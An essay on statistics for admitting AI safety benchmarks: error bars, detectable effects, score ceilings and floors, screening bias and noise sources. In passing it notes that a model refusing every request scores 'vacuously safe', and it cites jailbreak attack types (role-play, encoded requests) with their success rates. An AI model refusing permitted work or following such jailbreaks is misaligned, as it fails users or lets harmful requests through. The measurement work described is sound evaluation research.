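# Admission criteria for AI safety benchmarks, and whether they test that real differences can be told from noise

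## What an admission rule decides, and the statistics behind it

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that researchers use to measure how often an AI system behaves in an unsafe or unwanted way, for example by helping with a harmful request or by stating something it has grounds to think false. *BetterBench* (2024), a study of benchmark quality, adopts a more general definition of a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which a community of researchers has taken up as a shared framework for comparing methods. Before anyone relies on the results, someone has to decide whether the test is informative enough to use, usually by applying a few rules of thumb called admission criteria. The system under test should not already score near the top or near zero, and there should be enough test cases. These criteria are sensible, but it is not obvious that results from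 a benchmark that meets them can be used to distinguish a real difference between two systems from random variation.

### From items to a score

A benchmark consists of items, each an independently graded test case. The system responds to each item, a judge labels the response as safe or unsafe, and the score is the average of the labels. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. Their benchmarks cover the usual range of judges. Some apply a mechanical rule, such as a match against a reference answer, others use a second language model to grade free text, and a few grade the transcript of a whole multi-turn interaction.

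Some benchmarks report the share of safe responses, and others report the failure rate, which is the share of items on which the system behaves unsafely. The two add up to 100% and have the same random error, so the choice between them doesn't affect the statistics. It does change what "high" and "low" scores mean in an admission rule.

### Who admits a benchmark

The developer makes the first selection, by choosing the items and deciding how many to commission. Cost weighs heavily in this. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite a dataset of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label, and they observe that specialised benchmarks often hold only tens to hundreds of items per task. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the usual error bars rest.)

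An evaluator then chooses a suite from what developers have published. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of ten governments and the bodies that represent them. Its best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises third-party evaluators to consider whether a test's difficulty suits the intended use, whether the test has become too easy for leading models, and whether it has enough items. It sets no threshold for any of these. The *Technical Contribution Guide* for Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations for the British government's Inspect software, gives priority to tests on which frontier models still struggle or on which performance is "meaningfully distinguishable across models", but it does not specify how to test distinguishability. Inspect Evals has also loosened its admission process.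 According to its *About the Register*, since 8 May 2026 contributors list new evaluations in a register and host the code themselves, and most quality checks inform the user instead of blocking the entry.

Researchers who want a target to improve tend to be stricter. Chen and colleagues paired a model with a type of misbehaviour only if every safety benchmark for it met three numerical conditions. The baseline score (the untrained model's score) had to be below 0.9, to leave room for improvement. It also had to be above 0.05, because a score near zero may mean that the model lacks some ability rather than that it behaves badly. Finally, the benchmark needed at least 25 items, which they say keeps sampling variance low enough "to separate a real gain from noise", a statistical claim that can be checked.

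### Three uses that need different evidence

What counts as informative depends on what the user wants to learn. In a ranking, the user wants to know which of several systems is safer, so every gap between neighbours has to be distinguishable from noise. More comparisons also produce more false alarms. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally safe, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would declare about two of those pairs different. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, re-analysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) describes the extreme case, saturation, in which the differences between the top models fall within the uncertainty of the evaluation.

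Detecting a change in one system is a narrower task. A developer who retrains a model to lower its failure rate makes only one comparison, with both versions answering the same items, and can decide in advance the smallest improvement worth having. The developer can use the same design to check that a fix did no damage elsewhere. In that case the developer hopes to find no difference, and an insensitive test can show none even if the fix did damage.

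The last use involves only one system. Someone deciding on deployment may want to know whether its failure rate is below a limit, say 1%, and the evidence for that is an interval whose upper end is below the limit. The usual ceiling is counterproductive here, because a system that behaves safely on 99% of items would fail an admission rule of 0.9, even though it is just the kind of system one would ask this about. A benchmark can therefore be a poor target for improvement but a good way to check a limit, and a rule designed for one purpose should not be applied to the other without a new argument.

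### The standard error of a score

All three uses require some measure of noise, that is, of variation in a score that does not come from a difference between the systems. The simplest measure is the standard error of a proportion. Suppose that a system behaves safely on any one item with probability p. The result of a single item, counted as 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides this variance by n, and taking the square root returns it to the scale of the score:

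SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula with the observed score in place of the unknown p. He treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of items that somebody could have written. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the drawn items and the score on that whole population. This sampling error does not apply if readers care only about the items in the benchmark, though the system's own responses still vary randomly. Safety readers rarely care only about those items, since nobody expects users to send exactly the prompts in the test set.

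The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If one repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. Take a system that scores 70% on 200 items. Then p(1 − p) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, dividing by 200 gives 0.00105, and the square root is 0.0324, or 3.2 percentage points. Multiplied by 1.96 this comes to 6.35 points, so the interval runs from roughly 64% to 76%. The same calculation for other cases gives the following reach on either side of the score, in percentage points:

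| Items | Score 50% | Score 70% | Score 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 5.9 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The interval shrinks with the square root of n, so halving its width takes four times as many items. In percentage points, the interval is widest at a score of 50% and narrows towards 0% and 100%, but it can still be wide relative to a low failure rate. For example, a failure rate of 10% on 200 items has an interval from about 6% to 14%, so the true rate could be about 0.6 to 1.4 times the observed one.

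Small safety benchmarks often violate the formula's conditions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations in which they knew the true score, and at 100 items the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. When a system fails on every item or on none, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and shows no uncertainty. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval for small samples, both of which avoid this problem. The simple formula is therefore useless for a run without failures, which is the best result for anyone trying to show that a failure rate lies below a limit.

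The other condition is that items are independent. Developers often produce items in bulk by filling in a template, and a system that can handle one version can usually handle the rest. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, it was 9.2 points, while the formula for independent items gave about 3.4. A rule that counts only items would treat the two sets as equal. Chen and colleagues address this in their minimum of 25 by counting the underlying scenarios in a template-generated set.

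### Significance, power and the minimum detectable effect

An observed difference is significant at the 5% level if two equally good systems would show a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Miller illustrates this with two fictional models. One model's 2.5-point lead on a mathematics benchmark of 5,000 questions is significant, but its 3.1-point deficit on a programming benchmark of 164 questions is not.

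A non-significant result does not show that two systems are equal, because the test may have been too weak to detect a difference. Evaluation planners therefore also need to consider power, the probability that the test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true difference that a given design detects with that probability. It is larger than the significance threshold, which is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. If the true difference lay exactly on the threshold, noise would push the observed value below it about half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error.

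Users can estimate the MDE before running a test, because it depends on the number of items and on variances they can take from earlier results. Miller suggests that users who cannot add questions compute it and then "decide whether the eval is worth running". This is also an admission criterion, and it is more direct than a ceiling or a floor.

### Validity and resolvability

A benchmark has resolvability if the differences it is meant to show are at least as large as its MDE. It has validity if it measures the behaviour its name suggests. A benchmark can have either property without the other, but the two are easily confused because people call a benchmark "good" for either one.

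BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, has resolvability but doubtful validity. In one item, the system reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A system may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by BBQ accuracy resembled the rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The researchers did not compute an MDE for BBQ, but a ranking that was mostly noise would not agree so consistently with other rankings. BBQ evidently separates models, but perhaps by how well they reason. If so, adding items would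 make its scores more precise without making them a better measure of bias.

Chen and colleagues' use of IFEval illustrates the reverse case. They wanted to check that their safety training did not ruin the models for ordinary work, and one of their checks was IFEval, a benchmark of explicit instructions whose fulfilment a program can verify. Its validity as a test of instruction-following is hardly in dispute, because it measures nearly the same thing it is meant to assess. They used 200 prompts and rejected a method only if its 95% interval lay entirely below that of the model without this training. At a score of 70%, each interval extends about 6 points either side, so the intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of nearly 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points and say that the check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller decline. The check misses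 smaller declines partly because of the comparison rule, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

IFEval scores fell in all ten of their main experiments, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them, yet all ten methods passed the check. If the training had no effect on instruction-following, the chance of ten falls out of ten would be about one in a thousand. This calculation treats the experiments as independent, which is not quite right, because several share a model and all share the prompts. Together, the results point to a real loss, which no single application of the check could establish.

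Most of the effort in admitting a benchmark goes into checking its validity. Before admission, Chen and colleagues read about 25 items and 25 responses from each candidate and asked whether the labels were correct, whether the test differed from others in the suite, and whether it elicited the behaviour itself rather than a misunderstanding of the task. This reading finds faults that no formula would reveal, but it cannot show how large a difference must be for the benchmark to detect it.

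### The question to put to each rule

For every admission criterion, one can therefore ask whether satisfying it guarantees that a benchmark would detect a difference of the size that matters. The user has to specify that size, because it can't be derived from a baseline score or an item count. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items and a baseline score of 70%. It comfortably meets all three of Chen and colleagues' numerical conditions, and its headroom, the distance from the baseline to the optimum of 100%, is 30 points. A fix that closed half of the headroom would raise the score by 15 points, well beyond the interval's 6-point margin. A fix that closed a tenth of it would add 3 points and would usually go undetected.

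## Ceilings, floors and item screening based on baseline scores

Chen and colleagues used their ceiling of 0.9 to ensure room for improvement, and their floor of 0.05 to avoid mistaking a missing ability for misbehaviour. If several models met both limits on every benchmark for a kind of misbehaviour, the researchers chose the one with the most room to improve. They therefore studied, for example, deception in Gemma-2-2B and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) in Phi-4-mini.

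Both limits apply to a measured score, which contains noise. On a benchmark with the minimum of 25 items, a model with a true safe-response rate of 95% has about a one in eight chance of scoring below the 0.9 ceiling. A model with a true rate of 10% needs two safe responses to clear the floor and has a 27% chance of producing fewer. Their average benchmark has around 200 items, where such mistakes are rare unless the true rate is close to a limit.

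### Four manual checks

Three of the researchers' manual checks, already described, were for correct labels, distinctiveness and behavioural validity. To count as distinct, a benchmark had to differ from the others for the same misbehaviour in domain, data generation method, scorer or form of interaction. The fourth check was that a benchmark could finish within about 30 minutes. If it could not, the researchers used a representative subsample, or switched to a stronger judge after verifying that it reproduced the original grading.

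Reading 25 items will catch common faults but can miss less common ones. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the reader has a 93% chance of seeing at least one of them, but if 5% are wrong, the chance falls to 72%. A 5% error rate can matter a lot near the ceiling. If each wrong label turns a safe response into a failure, a perfectly safe model would score 0.95, and a model with a baseline of 0.9 would have 5 points of room to improve instead of the apparent 10. The runtime check can also reduce precision, because using only a quarter of the items doubles the standard error.

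### What a ceiling does for resolution

The standard error of a score shrinks towards both ends of the scale, so a high baseline is not obviously a statistical problem. It could still be one, because the differences between systems may shrink faster than the standard error.

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose that each system has an underlying tendency to behave safely, θ, that the items have a common difficulty d, and that the probability of a safe response follows a logistic curve:

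p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so a small change Δθ moves the score by about p(1 − p)Δθ. The standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing the first by the second gives the size of the change in standard errors:

√( n p(1 − p) ) × Δθ

The factor in front of Δθ is the benchmark's resolution at that baseline, and it is greatest at p = 0.5. The table shows the resolution at other baselines as a share of that maximum, and the number of items needed to match the resolution of 100 items at p = 0.5.

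| Baseline score | Resolution relative to 0.5 | Items needed to match 100 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44% | 526 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.7 | 92% | 119 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 278 |
| 0.95 | 44% | 526 |
| 0.99 | 20% | 2,525 |

On this model, a ceiling of 0.9 ensures that high baseline scores leave a benchmark with at least 60% of the resolution that its number of items could provide. The floor is more lenient and allows resolution to fall to 44%. These rules limit only the relative loss, so they don't establish that the remaining resolution is enough. For example, a benchmark of 1,000 items with a baseline of 0.95 has a resolution of 6.9, while one of 25 items with a baseline of 0.5 has a resolution of 2.5. The larger benchmark can detect differences in θ less than half as big as the smaller one can, but Chen and colleagues' rules would reject the larger benchmark and admit the smaller one.

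The model also assumes that all items are equally hard. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, which can make the average score misleading. If every system passes the same 100 of 200 items and fails the rest, they all score 50%, where the curve peaks, yet the benchmark cannot distinguish any two of them. A baseline in the middle of the range is informative only if the outcomes of individual items are also uncertain.

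The case for a ceiling on baseline scores depends on how we expect a fix to change scores. Suppose a fix adds 5 percentage points whatever the baseline. With 200 items and independent errors, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 5 points at a baseline of 0.5 and 3 points at 0.9, so the gain is easier to detect at the higher baseline. If the fix instead removes 20% of the remaining failures, it adds 10 points at 0.5 (two standard errors) but only 2 points at 0.9 (two thirds of a standard error). The second assumption seems more natural for safety training, and a ceiling makes most sense under it.

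*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four benchmarks for AI agents and used a jailbreak test with 50 forbidden prompts as an outside comparison. When the prompts were wrapped in one well-known role-play template, 11 of 22 models reached the test's ceiling by refusing every request, so the test could not rank those models against each other (55 of the 231 possible pairs). Averaging over three templates left no model at the ceiling. It also raised the test's correlation with AgentHarm, a benchmark that scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, from 0.50 to 0.72, with both figures adjusted for general knowledge. Some of that rise may come from having more responses per model, which reduces noise even without a ceiling. Still, making the test harder made it usable again, whereas an admission rule would have discarded it.

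### Headroom closed

A ceiling matters more for Chen and colleagues than the resolution curve suggests, because of the metric they use. They express each result as the share of the available headroom that a training method closes:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The optimum is 1. A value of 1 means that the trained model reaches it, 0 means no change, and a negative value means that the model got worse. This puts benchmarks with different baselines on a common scale, but it also divides the noise by the headroom. For a method that does nothing, with independent errors in the two scores, the standard error is approximately

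SE = √( 2p(1 − p)/n ) / (1 − p) = √( 2p / (n(1 − p)) )

With 200 items, the standard error for a useless method is 0.10 at a baseline of 0.5 and 0.30 at 0.9. At 0.99 it would be about 1.0, so a useless method could easily appear to close all of the headroom. One of their hallucination benchmarks, RAGTruth, had a baseline of 0.577. If it had the average number of items, the standard error would be about 0.12.

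Dividing by the headroom does no harm on a single benchmark, because it enlarges the real effect and the noise by the same factor. It causes problems when someone compares or combines results from several benchmarks. Closing 20% of the headroom looks the same at a baseline of 0.5 as at 0.9, although the first result is two standard errors from zero and the second is well within the noise.

Chen and colleagues combine results from the three to five benchmarks in a suite by taking the geometric mean, which they set to zero if a method scores at or below the baseline on any benchmark. A useless method has roughly an even chance of beating the baseline on each benchmark, so with three benchmarks it gets a positive score only about one time in eight. But the rule also gives a zero to some methods that make modest real improvements, more often when baselines are high. Suppose a method truly closes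 20% of the headroom on each of three 200-item benchmarks. Its chance of scoring zero overall is about 6% if the baselines are 0.5 and 56% if they are 0.9.

The same arithmetic helps interpret small differences in the metric. When the researchers stopped their AI agents from seeing one another's findings, the headroom closed on sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the truth) fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They call this result suggestive because each condition was a single run. If the three benchmarks had baselines near 0.5 and 200 items each, and the errors were independent, item noise alone would give the difference a standard error of nearly 6 points, about as large as the fall.

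### A floor, and a benchmark that began below it

A low baseline poses no comparable difficulty for this metric. At a baseline of 0.05, the standard error of the headroom closed is about 0.02, and scores have plenty of room to rise if the effect is large. A benchmark that would have failed a minimum baseline score can be used to test whether that minimum is justified.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small grid games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all of the games, while the best frontier AI system scored 0.50% in March 2026, a tenth of Chen and colleagues' floor. The foundation admitted games based on tests with people, so low AI scores did not rule a game out.

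According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that model had scored 62.7% by September on the Standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way. The usual standard error formula is for pass-or-fail scores, and these games award partial credit. The formula still gives an upper bound, because a score between 0 and 1 can't vary more than a pass-or-fail score with the same mean. For the 55 games in the organisers' semi-private set, the standard error at 62.7% is at most 6.5 points, and the rise of 62 points is more than nine times that. A floor of 0.05 would have excluded a benchmark that later showed one of the clearest differences between systems that year.

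The scoring formula partly explains why the early scores were so low. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that learn such games by writing programs, explains that later levels carry more weight and that the credit for a level falls with the square of the number of actions an agent needs relative to a human baseline. In a game of six levels, an agent that completes only the first can earn at most 1/21 of the total, or 4.8%. If it takes three times as many actions as the human baseline, it earns a ninth of that, or about 0.5%. An agent that scores close to zero may therefore still have completed a level.

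A baseline score may also reflect the test setup. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described two changes to the harness, which let the model retain its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. On one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with these changes. On the standard harness Sol scored 7.8%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize measured 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, and 62.7% with the standard one. The lower figure is the right one for comparing models, because the standard interface is the same for all of them. Even on that interface, Astra scored as low as 17.5% when the testers changed how much reasoning they allowed. Whether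 a benchmark meets an admission rule based on baseline scores therefore depends partly on the settings used.

Floor scores are defensible in ARC-AGI-3 because it tests capability, and a low score should reveal a missing ability. In a safety test, a missing ability interferes with the measurement. A model that cannot understand a document will make claims the document does not support, and a benchmark will record hallucinations that honesty training could not fix. Chen and colleagues faced a similar problem with GSM8K, the arithmetic test they used to check for side effects. They let the models write out their working, because models this small became so inaccurate when asked for only a final answer that their scores could not have shown further damage.

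This reply defends the floor as a check on validity, but doesn't make it a test of noise. Suppose a model behaves safely on 3% of 200 items and a fix raises this to 50%. The improvement is more than twelve standard errors, yet the floor would have ruled out the experiment and excluded a model whose unusually severe misbehaviour might be particularly worth fixing. A more direct approach is to test for the missing ability. MASK, one of their deception benchmarks, first establishes what a model believes when it isn't under pressure to lie, then counts a contradiction of that belief under pressure as a lie. If a model states a fact correctly in a neutral setting and denies it under pressure, ignorance cannot explain the denial. The manual check for behavioural validity serves the same purpose where no such control exists.

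A model can also get a high safety score because it lacks ability, and a floor doesn't prevent this. AgentHarm gives an agent credit for each part of a harmful task it completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three benchmarks, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, but one of the lowest scores for resisting instructions hidden in the data it processed. Its AgentHarm score doesn't show whether it refused many of the harmful tasks or was bad at them. A baseline of 0.89 would pass both of Chen and colleagues' limits.

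*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) raises the same possibility for attacks that put a request into code or unusual characters. A system that cannot decode the request will respond harmlessly whether or not it is safe. These attacks produced unsafe responses less than 15% of the time, compared with 35.7% for role-play attacks.

### Scores that a trivial policy can earn

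A baseline score is easier to interpret if one knows what a system could score without doing the task. Wang and colleagues checked this for R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 records of agents at work, 52.7% of them unsafe. A model reads each record and decides whether it is safe or unsafe. The main metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds).

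Consider a policy that answers "unsafe" every time. It finds every unsafe record, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share of unsafe records, π. Therefore

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

which is 0.690 when π is 0.527. Of the 21 models with valid results, five scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The model o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the safe records but missed enough of the unsafe ones to score 0.702, barely above the constant answer.

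Neither a ceiling of 0.9 nor a floor of 0.05 would reveal this problem, because 0.690 is well within both limits. A noise calculation wouldn't reveal it either. If a training method taught a model with an F1 of 0.45 to call everything unsafe, its score would rise to 0.690, closing 44% of the headroom. With 571 records, that gain would be far larger than the noise and would reflect a real change in the model, but the model would have become useless as a judge.

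Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the constant policy only 0.5. A model that scores 0.5 has shown no ability to tell the records apart, so 0.5 is a more sensible floor than 0.05. For any metric, an evaluator can calculate the scores of the obvious trivial policies in advance and count only scores above the best of them as evidence of the desired behaviour.

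A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of harmful requests. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe" and recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores. Chen and colleagues designed their scoring so that blanket refusal, hedging and constant rejection would not raise a model's score. The *ARC-AGI-3* developers ran a random player for up to a million steps and required that it never beat a level beyond the introductory one. None of these checks requires a baseline from a real model.

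### Screening items with the responses of existing systems

The rules described so far accept or reject whole benchmarks. Developers can also apply a baseline rule to each item, which may solve the problem of a benchmark made up of items that every system passes and items that every system fails. The Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, is a well-documented example. It gives a system plainly worded hazardous requests, then the same requests disguised by jailbreak techniques. The Resilience Gap is the difference between the rates of safe responses under the two conditions.

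Maple and colleagues began with about 12,000 public prompts and collected responses from 12 varied systems. They kept a prompt only if their automated judge found the responses from at least two systems unsafe. They then ranked the remaining prompts within each of 11 hazard categories by the number of systems that had responded safely, and kept the top 75 in each. Two people chose 24 prompts per category from these, favouring short, clear requests that would be easy to disguise, which left 264 prompts.

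The ceiling of 0.9 and the preference for safe responses suit changes in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues were looking for improvement, so they needed baseline scores with room to rise. Maple and colleagues were testing jailbreaks, which make a system less safe, so they needed systems to respond safely before the attack. In the violent crime category, the eight systems in the final evaluation gave safe responses to 98.4% of the plain requests, a baseline that Chen and colleagues would have rejected. Under attack, the rate of unsafe responses rose by 15.1 points, the largest increase in any category. For sexual content, 20.3% of the responses to plain requests were already unsafe, and the measured rate fell slightly under attack.

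Other benchmarks have used much stricter screens. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, both selected items that current models failed. This leaves ample room for progress and delays saturation, but it also pushes the systems used for screening towards the bottom of the scale, where the resolution curve is low. Because their low scores are partly a product of the filter, a floor of 0.05 would make little sense for such a benchmark. The MLCommons screen is less strict, since it requires some failures and then prefers prompts that most systems handle safely.

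### How screening on noisy responses biases later scores

When developers choose items based on a system's responses, the selection depends partly on chance. Suppose system A is given 1,000 prompts. It has a real weakness on 100 of them, where it fails 80% of the time, and it fails 10% of the time on the other 900. Its overall failure rate is 17%. The developers run it once and keep every prompt on which it fails. On average, they keep 80 of the prompts where it has a real weakness and 90 of the others, for a total of 170.

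On those 170 prompts, A's recorded failure rate is 100%. If the developers run A again unchanged, it will fail on about 64 of the 80 weak prompts and 9 of the other 90, or 43% of the total. Anyone comparing the two runs would see a 57-point drop and might credit it to a new training method. The filter did find harder prompts, since 43% is well above 17%, but the first run greatly exaggerates how hard they are.

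Two more systems, B and C, took no part in the screening. B has the same weaknesses as A, while C has the same overall failure rate as A but is weak on a different set of 100 prompts.

| Failure rate | All 1,000 prompts | 170 kept prompts, screening responses | 170 kept prompts, fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A (used for screening) | 17% | 100% | 43% |
| System B (same weak prompts) | 17% | not used | 43% |
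| System C (different weak prompts) | 17% | not used | 14% |

Fresh responses remove the part of the bias that comes from luck, so A and B correctly appear equally safe. The comparison between A and C is still unfair because the benchmark now over-represents A's weaknesses. A looks three times as unsafe as C, although their failure rates on the full set are identical. Adding more items of the same kind would shrink the error bars but leave the bias unchanged. The remedy is to compare only systems that had no part in the screening, though some bias may remain if one of them is a close relative of A, since it is likely to share A's weaknesses.

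Maple and colleagues collected fresh responses for their baseline, and the results suggest that screening had overstated how often the prompts drew unsafe responses. Every prompt they kept had drawn at least two unsafe responses from 12 systems, a rate of at least 16.7%. In the evaluation, the same plain prompts drew unsafe responses 11.1% of the time. The rate was below 16.7% in eight of the 11 categories, and in violent crime it was 1.6% (3 of 192 responses). Luck may not explain the whole decline, because the eight systems in the evaluation may have been safer than the 12 used for screening.

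Luck could explain much of it, though. Suppose a category has 1,000 prompts, each with a 5% chance of an unsafe verdict from any one system, whether because of the response or an error by the judge. If the verdicts are independent, about 99 prompts will receive exactly two unsafe verdicts from 12 systems. Of the prompts that pass the first filter, these have the most safe responses, so they rank highest and fill all 75 places. They would show a failure rate of 16.7% in the screening and 5% afterwards, and would be no more hazardous than the prompts left out. Requiring at least two unsafe responses and then preferring prompts with the fewest tends to select those with the weakest evidence of hazard. Human review provides some protection, because people can see whether a request has a clearly harmful aim.

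This kind of luck does not inflate the Resilience Gap, because the baseline and attack conditions both use fresh responses. The absolute rates need more caution because, as Maple and colleagues acknowledge, their prompts are not a random sample of each hazard. A rate of 11.1% therefore does not estimate how often these systems would fail on hazardous requests in general.

Maple and colleagues encountered the other part of the problem, bias against a screened system, when choosing attacks. To choose the settings for each jailbreak technique, they tried several on about 15 separate development prompts and kept those that worked best against three models. Their rules excluded any model used this way from the final evaluation, since the attacks would suit its weaknesses. One of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, was evaluated anyway, and one attack had also used it to write prompts. They discovered the overlap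 after collecting the responses. They warn that Qwen's measured gap may be too large, and they calculate that dropping the attack that used it to write prompts would not change its grade. For the next version, they plan to check the candidate systems, before testing begins, against a record of models used to develop attacks.

A milder version of this bias can occur when researchers choose a model by its baseline score. Chen and colleagues preferred the model with the most room to improve, which favours models whose measured scores were low by chance. Suppose five candidates are equally safe, each with a true score of 0.6 on four benchmarks of 200 items, and their errors are independent. The lowest of the five average scores will be about 2 percentage points too low. If the researchers kept that score as the baseline, a method that did nothing would appear to close about 5% of the headroom.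 Measuring the chosen model again on new items and using only the second result as the baseline would remove this bias.

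## Where measurement noise comes from and how it is estimated

Testing a system again on new items varies both the items and the system's responses. Other parts of an evaluation could also have been different, such as the prompt wording or the random choices made in training. An error bar reflects only the parts that varied in the data used to calculate it, so an evaluator has to know which parts those were.

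| Source of noise | What to repeat | Do more items reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Items drawn | Nothing, since the spread across items gives an estimate | Yes |
| Random responses | The response to each item | Yes |
| Prompt wording | Each item in several wordings | Only if items don't share a wording |
| Inconsistent judge | The grading of saved responses | Yes |
| Software environment | The evaluation, on another set-up | Usually not |
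| Training seed | The whole training run | No |

### How large each source is

Running a benchmark again cannot show how much the score depends on the items drawn, since every run uses the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with two training runs that began from the same model. Throughout training, both took the same test of 500 programming tasks, and one scored higher at every step. When Wang redrew 500 tasks at random for each run, the other often came out ahead. (A comparison task by task is more sensitive, but it needs an estimate of this noise too.)

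Safety tests provide good data on noise from random responses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). Another model graded every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 13% and 24% of prompts received different grades across the five seeds, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely word, 5% to 12% still did.

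Larsen concludes that one response per prompt is not enough for a reliable safety assessment. This holds for a verdict on a single prompt, but the share of prompts that flip exaggerates the noise in the overall score. A prompt with a 5% chance of an unsafe response will produce a mixed result in 23% of sets of five responses and in 64% of sets of twenty, even though the model is equally random in both cases. Flips on different prompts also largely cancel out in the overall score. For Llama 3.1 8B, which flipped most at temperature 1.0, on average 92.6% of the five responses to a prompt received the most common grade for that prompt. This implies that random variation in responses adds a standard error of at most about 1 percentage point to the refusal rate over all 876 prompts.

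The amount of randomness depends heavily on the subject. For the same model across all 20 settings, 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material had fewer than 16 responses with the same grade, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. Two benchmarks with the same number of items and baseline score could therefore differ a good deal in how repeatable their results are.

Evidence on how prompt wording affects scores comes mostly from outside safety research. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) tested language models in business applications. When they rewrote the descriptions in a prompt for classifying users' intentions, accuracy rose by 4.6 points with one model, fell by 3.4 with a second and did not change with a third. Repeating the test with the original wording, however many times, would not have revealed this. In the 50-prompt jailbreak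 test discussed earlier, the choice of role-play template had an even larger effect.

A judge can add its own noise. Grynets and colleagues had a language model grade translated database code, and it changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items even at temperature 0. In Larsen's data, Qwen 2.5 flipped on 81 prompts at temperature 0, and the judge alone caused at least 9 of those flips. Regrading saved responses isolates this inconsistency but doesn't detect mistakes the judge makes every time.

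Larsen attributes the other flips at temperature 0 to the software environment, most likely to rounding differences in parallel computation on graphics processors. A bigger fault occurred in one of the evaluations run by Grynets and colleagues, when a network outage caused the software to record 109 failures unrelated to the model. Differences between well-run set-ups can be small. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared scores that developers had reported on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with its own results. For seven models, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, the two scores differed by 0.2 to 2.8 points, always within one standard error. But on ARC-AGI-3, a change of harness moved a single model's score by 37 points.

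To test whether a training method works, an evaluator also has to repeat the training with different seeds, which are numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small models further on ordinary instruction data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then tested the results on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a safe model should refuse. The harmfulness score is the share of requests fulfilled, and the widest of its 40 ranges across seeds was 0.73 to 0.82. The usual effect is smaller, and randomness in the models' responses may account for part of it.

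A training seed shifts the results on many items together, so a longer benchmark does not average out the shift. Suppose different seeds produce models whose true safety varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. A score of 70% on 200 items then has a total standard error of 4.4 points as a measure of the training method. With 2,000 items, the error is still 3.2 points, nearly all of it from the seed. A minimum number of items, such as the 25 that Chen and colleagues required, therefore does not reduce this noise. Seed noise does not affect a comparison of two finished models, because the models are fixed.

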